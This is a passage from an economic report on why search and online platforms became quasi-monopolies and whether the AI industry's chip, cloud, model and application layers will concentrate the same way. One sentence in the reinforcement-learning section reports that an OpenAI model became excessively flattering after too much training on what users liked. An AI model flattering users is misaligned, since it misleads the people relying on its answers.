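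A term that is rare at Cliqz may be common at Bing. Terms with fewer than 100 searches a year make up about 39% of searches on Bing, far below the 74% that Klein and colleagues count as rare at Cliqz. For the rarest terms, even Google has little data to share. If Google has 4.28 times as much data as Bing, a term searched three times on Bing will have been searched only about 13 times on Google. Another 1,000 searches for every term would raise Bing's click-through rate to 25.0%, slightly higher than it would be with all of Google's data.

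The dispute over personal data remains open. Allcott and colleagues estimate what Bing would gain from more searches, but not what it would gain from knowing what Google knows about the people making them. If Schäfer and Sapi's result still holds, the estimate omits part of Google's advantage. But that result comes from logs that are 16 years old, and Klein and colleagues cite a 2019 German study in which Google's results varied by region but rarely by person.

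### Whether users respond to better results

Better results keep a leader ahead only if they attract users, and evidence from Bing suggests that they attract few. When Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results for some people, clicks on the top link fell by 15 percentage points, about 12 times the improvement Bing could expect from Google's data. Yet Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points. If a smaller change in quality has a proportionally smaller effect, Google's data would add about 0.3 points to Bing's share, or 0.8 if the true effect of the reversal was at the upper end of the margin of error.

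In the full model, the feedback loop enlarges any change in market share by only about 1%, so g is roughly 0.01. The loop could be stronger than this, because the model leaves out word of mouth and people might react more to years of poor results than to two weeks of them. Still, g would have to be many times larger for data alone to explain why Google has nearly the whole market.

### Why the default matters

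The experiment with Google users points instead to their lack of experience with rivals. It began in spring 2024 with 2,354 participants, of whom 1,461 kept the study's browser extension for the full two months and met the other conditions for the analysis. The table shows what happened to those who started out on Google, including those who turned down a payment but not those whose search results the researchers reversed or whose ads they blocked.

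| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches one to two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to edit bookmarks | 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked people to choose a default search engine and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 22% |
| Default Change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 40% |

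The Active Choice and Switch Bonus groups both chose freely with the same help, so the difference between them comes from having used Bing. Before trying it, Google users expected Bing's links to be almost as poor as the reversed ones. Bing users were no more likely to choose Google after using it for two weeks than if the researchers had just asked them to choose. They seem to have already known how good Google was.

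Many Google users had only a weak preference. Offering people $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share during that time to 31%, 64% and 74%. In the model the researchers fitted to these results, the median Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after having tried it. The 21-cent difference matters because so many people are close to indifferent.

Inattention explains why the Default Change group used Bing even more than the Switch Bonus group, despite having only two days' experience with it. In a follow-up survey of Default Change participants still using Bing, 38% said they wanted to use it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. The researchers estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine, and that the effort of changing the setting is equivalent to a cost of less than a cent.

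Hovenkamp (2023), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, models defaults as creating switching costs that nudge people toward one search engine. The experiment suggests that defaults instead keep people from finding out that a rival is better than they expected. Google pays other companies more than $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and phones, but this stops few people from using a rival they already want, since most think they prefer Google. People may also get used to whichever search engine they have, as 57% of those who chose to stay with Bing said they had. The simulated effects on market share are nearly the same under either explanation.

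### What would happen if the rules changed

Allcott and colleagues used their model to simulate several policies for US desktop search. Consumer surplus is the benefit users get beyond what they pay, measured here in dollars per person per year.

| Change | Google's share | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | $0 |
| Choice screen for new Chrome users | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default on all browsers | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
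| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| No inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

A choice screen, which asks people to pick a search engine when they first install a browser, changes little because most people pick Google. Making Bing the default has a large effect on market share, but it harms the many people who strongly prefer Google and never switch back. How much it harms them depends on how strong their preferences are. Under the model's assumptions, nobody would need to be paid more than $25 to use Bing for two weeks. Raising that limit to $50 increases the loss to about $110 a year.

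Letting people use Bing for two weeks before they choose a search engine would move about 15% of the market. The estimated change in consumer surplus is a six-cent gain, or an 18-cent loss with the $50 limit, so users would probably be about as well off as before. The calculation assumes that people do this every six years, when they replace their computers.

A policy can help users without reducing Google's share. Asking everyone to choose a search engine, including people whose browser defaults to Bing, would raise Google's share slightly, to 89.1%. It would also add $5.47 to consumer surplus, nearly as much as removing every obstacle, because many people on Microsoft's Edge browser would rather use Google.

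Data sharing has little effect in the simulation because Bing's results improve only slightly and most Google users never see them. Even if everyone knew exactly how good both search engines were and could switch freely, sharing data would lower Google's market share by less than half a percentage point. The participants were richer and more educated than American adults overall, but adjusting for this gave similar results.

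The simulations hold firms' behaviour fixed, which is the main reason not to dismiss data sharing. Klein and colleagues cite a theory in which smaller firms do not invest in better search because a leader with more data can copy any improvement at lower cost. Under that theory, sharing data would encourage both sides to innovate, and they consider sharing necessary for competition, though probably not sufficient. Hagiu and Wright describe an opposing effect, in which firms that expect to have to share their data have less reason to attract customers with low prices early on, which can leave customers worse off. US and European authorities have pursued data sharing as a remedy for Google's dominance, but the simulations cannot show which of these effects would be larger.

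Microsoft tried to compete through better technology by adding ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, but Google's share of search had barely changed by September 2024. Klein and colleagues take this as a sign that data matter more than algorithms. The experiment's explanation fits at least as well, since people who never open Bing cannot notice that it has improved.

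## Does capital accumulate in the firms that are already largest?

Money is the third common explanation for quasi-monopoly. A large firm can outspend its rivals on research, reinvest its profits, buy start-ups that might threaten it and expand into neighbouring markets. Microsoft, for example, has kept Bing running for years on about 5% of the world's searches, which few other companies could afford to do.

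However, having more to spend does not by itself put a firm proportionally further ahead. Suppose one firm has $100 billion and another has $50 billion, and both earn 10% a year and reinvest all of it. After ten years they have $259 billion and $130 billion. The gap in dollars has more than doubled, but the larger firm is still twice the size of the smaller one. Its proportional lead grows only if its investments earn a higher return than its rival's, or if it can raise money more cheaply.

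### Costs that grow with the market

A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market, such as money spent on research or advertising. The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that whether a growing market has room for more firms depends on whether technology sets the sunk cost or firms choose it.

In a simple version of his model, N equal firms serve customers who spend S in total, and each firm earns S/N² before sunk costs. Firms enter until this profit just covers the sunk cost. If entry always costs $100 million, a market worth $400 million supports two firms and a market worth $10 billion supports ten.

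Sutton called sunk costs endogenous when firms decide how much to spend on making their product more attractive. Suppose a product of quality q costs an amount proportional to q^β to develop. The number of firms then satisfies

N + 1/N − 2 = β/2.

The size of the market no longer affects the number of firms. If doubling the quality doubles the cost, β is 1 and the market has two firms. Each spends $100 million when the market is worth $400 million, and $2.5 billion when it is worth $10 billion. A larger market makes every improvement more valuable, so both firms spend more, and a third could not enter profitably. If cost rises faster with quality, firms stop spending sooner and more of them survive, with four when β is 4.5.

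Information technology can favour large firms in a similar way, because much of its cost is fixed. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Walmart, which has invested heavily in technology to track its supplies and stock. Smaller shops arguably could not afford to do the same.

Sutton's argument requires customers to respond to quality, and the experiments with Bing suggest that search users barely do. Microsoft could also match much of Google's spending. Sunk costs may therefore better explain why there are so few search engines than why one of them has 90% of the market.

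### Reinvesting profits and buying rivals

A firm that invests its own profits does not have to persuade outside investors, who know less about the project and usually want a higher return for taking the risk. A profitable leader can therefore pursue ideas that a start-up could not finance. This advantage shrinks when investors are eager to fund start-ups. Stucke and Ezrachi report in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that almost a third of venture capital investment in 2024 went to AI companies.

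A leader can also use its profits to buy a potential rival, sometimes only to shut down the rival's project. Suppose an incumbent earns $100 million from a drug. A start-up could spend $20 million to develop a competing drug that would earn it $40 million, for a profit of $20 million, and cut the incumbent's earnings to $50 million. If the incumbent owned both drugs, they would earn $110 million together, so the second would add only $10 million, less than it cost to develop. But stopping the new drug saves the incumbent $50 million. It can pay the start-up $30 million, abandon the project and still be $20 million better off than if it had faced the competition.

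Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for such purchases among more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same kind of condition by the same biological mechanism. Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue after the purchase than projects bought by companies without such a drug, although the two groups had developed at similar rates beforehand.

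The drop was concentrated where few other drugs competed and where the buyer's patent was far from expiring, because a new rival would cost the buyer most there. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the value at which companies had to notify the US competition authorities, and buyers were especially likely to end the projects in those deals.

The pattern also held for start-ups with only one drug, which makes it less likely that buyers were just dropping weak projects to concentrate on better ones. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, which makes it less likely that buyers mainly wanted the scientists. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied, or about 46 to 63 a year, were made to end a competing project. They cannot say whether society would be better off without these acquisitions, since the hope of being bought may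 encourage people to found start-ups.

These percentages cannot be applied to technology platforms. Regulators track each drug through standard stages of testing, but outsiders can rarely tell what happened to unfinished software. A platform may also gain more by keeping a rival's product than by shutting it down. Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp and still runs both, so the acquisitions removed two independent competitors while their products remained available.

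### Moving into neighbouring markets

Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft each lead in several connected markets. Stucke and Ezrachi call this position an ecosystem and argue that it gives a firm more power than a single dominant platform would. Data and customers from one market help the firm in the next, and it can set terms for smaller firms that depend on it. Stucke and Ezrachi worry that the same companies will extend their control across the AI supply chain, from computing power to finished applications.

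They picture a competitive supply chain as one with many rivals at each stage and no firm active at more than one stage. This seems too strict, because a large company that enters a neighbouring market can bring competition to it. Google and Amazon, for example, design their own AI chips and are among the few companies able to challenge Nvidia. Such expansion can make an individual market less concentrated while giving a few firms control of more of the economy.

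### When a lead compounds

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a more general argument in his essay *Balance of power* (2025). If an actor with twice the resources of another can make more than twice the progress, its lead will grow. Suppose the ratio between them rises from 2 to 2.02 in a year. If the same power law continues to hold, next year's ratio r′ depends on this year's ratio r by

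r′ = r^1.0144.

The ratio is about 4 after 50 years and 18 after 100. It grows faster as it gets larger, by 1% a year at first and by about 4% a year once it reaches 18.

If the lead is measured in doublings, so that a ratio of 2 is one doubling and a ratio of 4 is two, increasing returns add about 1.4% to it each year. The lead shrinks if the smaller actor can recover more than 1.4% of it each year by copying the leader or hiring its staff.

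| Share of the lead recovered each year | Ratio after 50 years | Ratio after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 17.9 |
| 1% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 3% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The outcome depends on the difference between two small rates and on how imitation works. The 1% in Buterin's example is an illustration rather than a measurement. If imitation instead lowers the ratio by a flat 2% a year, it will wear down a lead of 2 but not a lead of 5, which would grow by more than 2% a year without imitation. A follower would then have to start catching up while the lead is still small.

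Buterin names two forces that kept leads from growing in the past. One is diseconomies of scale, meaning costs rise as an organisation grows. Large organisations spend more effort on internal communication, and their departments often work against one another. The other is diffusion, the spread of knowledge, technology and control from leaders to others. Employees change jobs, competitors take products apart to see how they work, and poorer countries learn from richer ones.

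Buterin thinks both forces have weakened. Automation lets a small staff run a worldwide service, so a firm can grow with less internal friction. Companies can also now let people use a product without letting them inspect or change it. In the past, someone who bought a machine could open it up, but a user of Google's search engine sees only the results. Buterin grants that ideas may spread faster than ever over the internet, but he thinks control does not. He proposes requiring more diffusion by law.

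Capital plausibly accumulates in the firms that are already largest in online services, but most firms do not last long enough for a lead to compound for 50 years. Stucke and Ezrachi cite research showing that half of the American companies that join the stock market in a given year are gone within about 10.5 years. If that rate stayed constant, only about 4% would remain after 50 years. Some of the companies that disappear were bought, so their assets may well have gone to a larger firm. The few technology companies that have led for decades are exceptions, and a general law that large firms grow larger does not explain why they lasted when most firms did not.

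### A century of rising concentration

American business as a whole has been growing more concentrated since long before the internet existed. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) estimates from tax statistics that the largest 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. The share held by the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88% over the same period. Sales are less concentrated, but the top 1%'s share of them also rose, from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018.

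The timing differed between industries. The table shows the top 1%'s average share of assets within each sector.

| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |

Concentration in manufacturing and mining rose mostly before the 1970s, so software cannot have caused it. Software might have contributed to the later rise in services and trade. Buterin's reasons for expecting leads to grow are mostly recent, so they can explain at most part of a trend that started much earlier.

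These figures do not show that particular markets became quasi-monopolies. The United States had about 5.8 million corporations in 2010, so the top 1% was about 58,000 companies. A national chain that opens shops in new towns raises concentration in the whole economy, but it may give people in each town more choice. Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power, and they found no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales.

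The tax statistics also do not identify individual firms. The largest corporations of 2018 may be mostly different firms from the largest of 1931, in which case capital has accumulated in large firms but not in the same ones throughout. Studies of only the 20 or so largest companies tend to find weaker trends.

Autor and colleagues used census data on individual firms since 1982, covering six sectors from manufacturing to finance. They found that sales shifted toward each industry's most productive firms, which they call superstars. The industries that concentrated most also had faster growth in productivity and innovation. If large firms had simply stopped facing competition, one would expect slower growth in those industries.

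Autor and colleagues doubt that weak antitrust enforcement is the main cause, because they found similar patterns in Europe, where the authorities had acted more aggressively against large firms. They suggest that tougher competition could produce superstar firms, since more customers go to the best firm when they can compare prices easily. Network effects and the fixed cost of information technology would lead to much the same pattern, and the data do not cleanly separate these causes. A firm can also win its position by being better and then protect it by other means.

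### The dispute over markups

Markups are a more direct sign of market power than size. A markup is the ratio of price to marginal cost, so a product that sells for $13 and costs $10 to supply has a markup of 1.3. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average American markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The paper is among the most cited evidence that competition has declined.

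Accounts rarely report marginal cost, so they inferred it. Their estimate for each firm is

markup = θ × sales / cost of goods sold,

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of inputs such as materials and labour. If θ is 0.9, a firm with sales of $150 million and costs of $100 million has a markup of 1.35.

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, reran the calculation and got a very different result. The original code had dropped 27% of the observations, mostly because the firms did not report overheads separately, and the article did not mention this. Ford, UPS and Delta Air Lines are among the firms that have not consistently reported overheads. With these observations restored, finance and insurance accounted for nearly all of the rise. For all other companies, the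 average markup rose from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

The figures for financial firms are doubtful, because the data count the interest a lender receives as sales but usually leave out the interest it pays. By this method, the estimated markup of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016.

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger replied that a few unusual drug companies drove the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the entire drug industry and the results changed little, which convincingly answers the objection. De Loecker and Eeckhout still conclude in a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, that markups have risen since 1980, largely because high-markup firms gained market share.

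In both sets of estimates, sales moved toward firms with high markups, and the highest markups rose while the median did not. But Benkard and colleagues find that, outside finance, existing firms' own markups fell on average. This fits Autor and colleagues' account, in which some firms outgrow others, better than it fits a general loss of competition.

Neither side's estimates separate technology platforms from other companies. The companies with the highest markups could include software firms, but it is impossible to tell how much of a high markup is excess profit without knowing the firm's fixed costs.

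### What the largest cloud companies spend and borrow

Capital spending, the money firms put into lasting assets such as buildings and equipment, gives a more direct view of the technology industry. The three largest cloud companies and Meta expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips for AI. That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). The company figures below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

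| Company | Forecast for 2026 made in January | Forecast made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. This is roughly what Sutton's model predicts. As the expected market for AI grows, each company spends more to keep up with the others, which raises the amount a newcomer must match. The spending has not yet determined who wins, though. Amazon has the largest budget of the four, but its share of the cloud market fell over the past year.

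The companies no longer pay for all this out of profits. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have borrowed around $500 billion since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank expects hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. That would be about 8% of all bonds issued worldwide by borrowers with good credit ratings.

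The bonds are equivalent to roughly 40% of the four companies' planned capital spending. The share actually borrowed could be lower, because some of the bonds may replace old debt and the Bank may be counting other companies too, or higher, because the bond figure excludes leases and private loans. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also gives a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion for AI-related borrowing by a wider range of companies in 2026.

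The ability to borrow on this scale is an advantage of size, since few newcomers could raise such sums. But the debt also makes the leaders more vulnerable, because they have to repay it even if customers buy less AI than they expect. Investors are already asking for higher returns, and Oracle, a smaller cloud company, is facing worries about its debt and delayed projects. If demand falls short, the firms that invested most could lose most, and a competitor might buy their data centres for much less than they cost to build.

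## Is the AI industry heading for the same concentration?

The borrowing behind AI data centres will pay off only if someone earns large profits from AI, and it is not obvious who will. An AI product depends on several markets. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the app sends the question to one of OpenAI's models. The model runs in a data centre owned by a cloud company such as Microsoft, on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. One of these markets can become a quasi-monopoly while another stays competitive.

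*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. It describes chips and cloud computing as highly concentrated, and warns that firms in those layers can extend their power to models and applications.

| Layer | Who leads | Main obstacles for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
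| Chips | Nvidia in design, TSMC in manufacturing | Years of development, and software written for Nvidia's chips |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with about 61% of spending | The cost of data centres |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others | Training costs, and a shortage of chips and researchers |
| Applications | Many companies, with ChatGPT the largest chatbot | Rivals' apps that come built into phones and office software |

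Concentration in chips goes beyond Nvidia. As of 2024, only Samsung could make chips as small and powerful as TSMC's. The smallest chips also require printing machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which charged up to $200 million for each.

The model layer looks quite different. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that 47 developers offered language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Eight developers had a model that offered the best quality at its price, up from two three years earlier, and models kept that position for only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year.

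Falling prices do not prove that competition is strong, since a monopolist also tends to lower its price when its costs fall. They also do not always lower bills, because AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, process far more text per task than chatbots do. If a task uses ten times as much text, it costs twice as much even after an 80% price cut. The OECD describes the model market as highly oligopolistic despite the new entrants, and expects the risks to competition to grow.

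### Why models might concentrate

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) starts from the cost of training, which a developer pays before anyone uses the model. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023, and spending on the most advanced models has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, training one model would cost about $350 billion in 2030. Korinek and Vipra warn against extrapolating too far, since no industry can outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

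Whether higher costs push firms out depends on how fast revenue grows. In the simple version of Sutton's model, the number of firms is the square root of market size divided by the cost of entry. Suppose a market supports ten developers. If training costs triple each year while revenue only doubles, the market has room for three after five years. If revenue also triples, all ten can stay. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or revenue will grow faster.

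But developers choose how much to spend on training. As in Sutton's other case, extra revenue may therefore pay for larger training runs instead of supporting more firms.

Newcomers also struggle to get chips, data and researchers. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power, so a new company has to pay them more to join. Google and Meta can train models on material from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, while other websites increasingly block AI developers from collecting their content. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 finding that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software.

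They expect network effects to matter less for AI than for social media, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can help a lagging firm catch up if each additional piece of data adds little enough.

AI also has a possible cause of concentration that earlier platforms lacked. Models help with programming and research, so the lab with the best model may build the next one fastest. Google said in 2024 that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

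Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build at first, and each later generation takes 10% less time than the one before. A rival that follows the same path six months behind the leader starts out half a generation behind. After seven generations, building a new one takes 5.7 months, so the same six-month delay puts the rival more than a full generation behind. The delay itself could grow if the leader keeps its best model for its own use.

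This feedback would weaken if each advance were much harder than the last, or if a shortage of chips for experiments were the main limit on research. So far, it has not kept any one lab well ahead of the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original version, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

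### How followers catch up

Goldstein and Salib accept that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is expensive to train, but they argue that matching it six months later is cheap. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, released in 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure omits similar costs, and that others can now use DeepSeek's methods without repeating the research.

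They give two reasons to expect this to continue. The first is better training methods, which halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $35 million in a year and $12.5 million in two years.

The other reason is that performance improves slowly as computing power grows. Suppose a model's error rate falls with the computing power C used to train it according to

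error rate = k × C^−0.05,

where k is a constant. Halving the error rate then takes about a million times as much computing power. But a developer with only a tenth of the leader's computing power has an error rate just 12% higher.

Small differences in error rates can still matter a lot for agents. If one mistake ruins a 100-step task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of its attempts, while one that is right 98% of the time succeeds in only 13%. Followers may therefore constrain the price of simple uses, such as drafting an email, more than the price of long and valuable ones.

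Goldstein and Salib conclude that AI is not a natural monopoly, partly because training costs are small compared with demand. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the yearly cost of running OpenAI's models at about $5 billion, and the company's 2025 revenue at over $13 billion. On these figures, AI would still be a natural monopoly by the standard definition, because one firm could serve the market for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion between them. But the second firm would add only 17% to the total cost, and revenue would easily cover the costs of both.

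The conclusion depends on the $1 billion figure, which is speculative and excludes salaries and failed experiments. If staying near the frontier cost each firm $5 billion a year, two firms would spend $15 billion, more than the market's revenue. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the frontier companies lose money and attribute the losses mainly to investment in research and growth.

The industry's history supports them better than these estimates do. In 2017 Google had the money, the data centres and the newly invented design behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. For other examples of newcomers succeeding, Goldstein and Salib cite an article from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that represents technology companies and has an interest in the market looking competitive.

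### Distillation and access to chips

Followers may also have been helped by distillation, which Goldstein and Salib leave out of their explanation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which can give a follower some of the leader's abilities without the same research. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

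Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one US official called it Washington's main explanation for the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors.

The United States has also restricted access to chips. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad, so they did not have to import any. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

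Restrictions on distillation and foreign data centres may soon widen the six-month gap if Chinese companies have been catching up mainly through these, but should have little effect if better training methods mattered more. The evidence so far doesn't show which is the case, though the models Chinese companies release over the next year should help. Even if they fall further behind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would still compete with one another.

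Cheap alternatives also depend on companies being willing to give models away. Many companies behind the leaders release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta released its Llama models this way because it earned its money from advertising and had entered the market too late to sell access to a leading model. A company in that position may stop giving its models away if they become good enough to charge for.

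### Should the leaders earn more?

Goldstein and Salib argue that a little market power can encourage innovation. About four companies compete at the frontier of AI, and cheaper models catch up within months. A company that moves ahead can therefore charge high prices for long enough to profit from its research, but must keep innovating once competitors catch up. Goldstein and Salib think this may be close to the best arrangement and advise governments to do nothing about market power for now, but their case for leaving the industry alone depends on competitors being able to keep up.

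The argument for some market power is also hard to reconcile with a scenario that Goldstein and Salib describe for 2045. In it, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, together about 6% of the world economy, but competition keeps their profit margins at around 1%. Prices barely exceed the cost of running the models, so the companies would struggle to recover the cost of training, like the owners of two competing ping-pong ball factories.

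### Learning from tasks instead of users

Early language models improved mainly by learning from more human writing, which made it plausible that the company with the most users would gain a lasting advantage from their conversations. Goldstein and Salib argue that reinforcement learning has made this much less likely. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts a hard problem, such as a mathematical question whose answer a computer can check. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. A developer most needs good problems and reliable ways to check the answers, which its engineers can create without users.

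Data from users can even make a model worse. In 2025 OpenAI found that one of its models had become excessively flattering, which Goldstein and Salib take as a sign of too much training on what users liked. The argument about user data seems right for mathematics and much of programming, where answers are easy to check, but it is less certain for other work. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model learning to do an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's actions. Companies whose agents already do such work for customers might be the first to learn from it.

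Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of computing power, because the model has to attempt each problem many times. Korinek and Vipra note that methods like this replace data with computing power. Such methods may therefore help a start-up with few users while making it more dependent on the owners of chips and data centres.

### What paying customers do

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether customers are loyal to one AI company. It identifies payments for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in data on 114 billion card transactions by 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026.

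In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of these services, and nearly all of them paid $30 a month or less. 2.4% of consumers paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic, so OpenAI had about five in six of the paying consumers. Although that share looks like a quasi-monopoly, OpenAI's customers do not seem hard to lure away.

Only 20% to 45% of customers, depending on the company, were still subscribing a year later. At the same rates, 4% to 20% would remain after two years. Some who leave may return to a free version, so this alone does not show that they prefer a rival. More people switched companies when a major new model came out, which is better evidence that they do.

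Fewer customers now pay for several services at once. That would be a warning sign in a market with strong network effects, but Egan and colleagues have a more reassuring explanation. As each company's models became able to do more, a second subscription added less, and customers came to see the services as substitutes.

Someone may pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because each makes the other more useful, or because they like AI. Egan and colleagues separated these explanations with a model fitted to data on the same people over time. They found that people differ greatly in how much they value AI but have much weaker preferences between companies, and that they are very sensitive to price. They conclude that consumers will receive much of the benefit from AI unless one company's models become substantially better than the rest.

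The study excludes free users and business customers. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, but only about 20% of Anthropic's. Two of the four authors have ties to Fiserv, a payments company, one of them as a paid consultant.

Businesses may find it harder to switch than consumers do, and data on consumers' card payments would not show this. A company that gives an agent access to its internal systems has to set up permissions, test the agent's work and train staff to use it. The OECD warns that security concerns could add to these costs and lead customers to buy AI and security software together from one large supplier. If an agent has learned how an office works, a new supplier's agent would also have to learn it again.

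Defaults could also matter. Google and Microsoft already include AI in their email and office software. An assistant built into a phone or a spreadsheet could benefit from the same inattention that kept people on Bing in the search experiment.

Two other studies also find little sign of a single winner. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, summarised by the University of Maryland, used app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It found that the whole category tended to grow around the time of major launches, and it found little evidence that the leading assistants took users from one another. This may be partly because the market is young and people can install a second free app without giving up the first.

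Charles River Associates' *Contested Ground*, which draws on a survey of business leaders, is cautiously optimistic, concluding that the economics of AI differ meaningfully from those of earlier internet markets. The firm sells economic advice to companies, so its conclusion deserves some caution.

### Why market shares are hard to measure

OpenAI had a large early lead, with 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, according to Korinek and Vipra. Another 30% went to Microsoft products that used OpenAI's models. OpenAI's share has probably fallen since then. Its annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by March 2026, but Anthropic was narrowing the gap, according to a news report that Goldstein and Salib cite. Egan and colleagues found that the share of consumers paying Anthropic had recently grown.

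No single measure covers the whole market, as Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, explains. His article appeared in a special issue prepared with the International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market think tank. He considers four possible measures:

- **Revenue** leaves out models that people download and run for free.
- **Tokens**, the small pieces of text that models process, give extra weight to agents, which may use thousands of them on a simple task.
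- **Downloads** count a model that serves a million people the same as one that nobody opens.
- **Web traffic** misses phone apps and businesses that connect their own software to a model.

When reliable market shares are unavailable, Thomas would have authorities examine the effects of competition directly, including by surveying customers. This matters for the model layer because a company could have most of the visitors but a minority of the revenue, or the reverse.

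### Nvidia and Hugging Face

A firm that dominates one layer can also use its position to gain power in another. Korinek and Vipra worry that a cloud company could favor its own AI division by denying rival developers computing power or offering them worse terms. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models.

Combining layers can also lower prices. Suppose one company controls chips and another controls cloud computing, their production costs are zero, and customers buy 12 − p units at a price of p dollars. The chip company does best by charging the cloud company $6 a unit, and the cloud company then charges customers $9 and sells three units. If the companies merged, they would add one markup instead of two, so they would charge customers $6 and sell six units. Their combined profit would rise from $27 to $36. This benefit has to be weighed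 against the harm if the merged company shuts out its rivals.

US authorities now face such a case. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, according to Euronews' *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn* (2026). Nvidia says the platform will stay independent and not favour Nvidia's chips. The company still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

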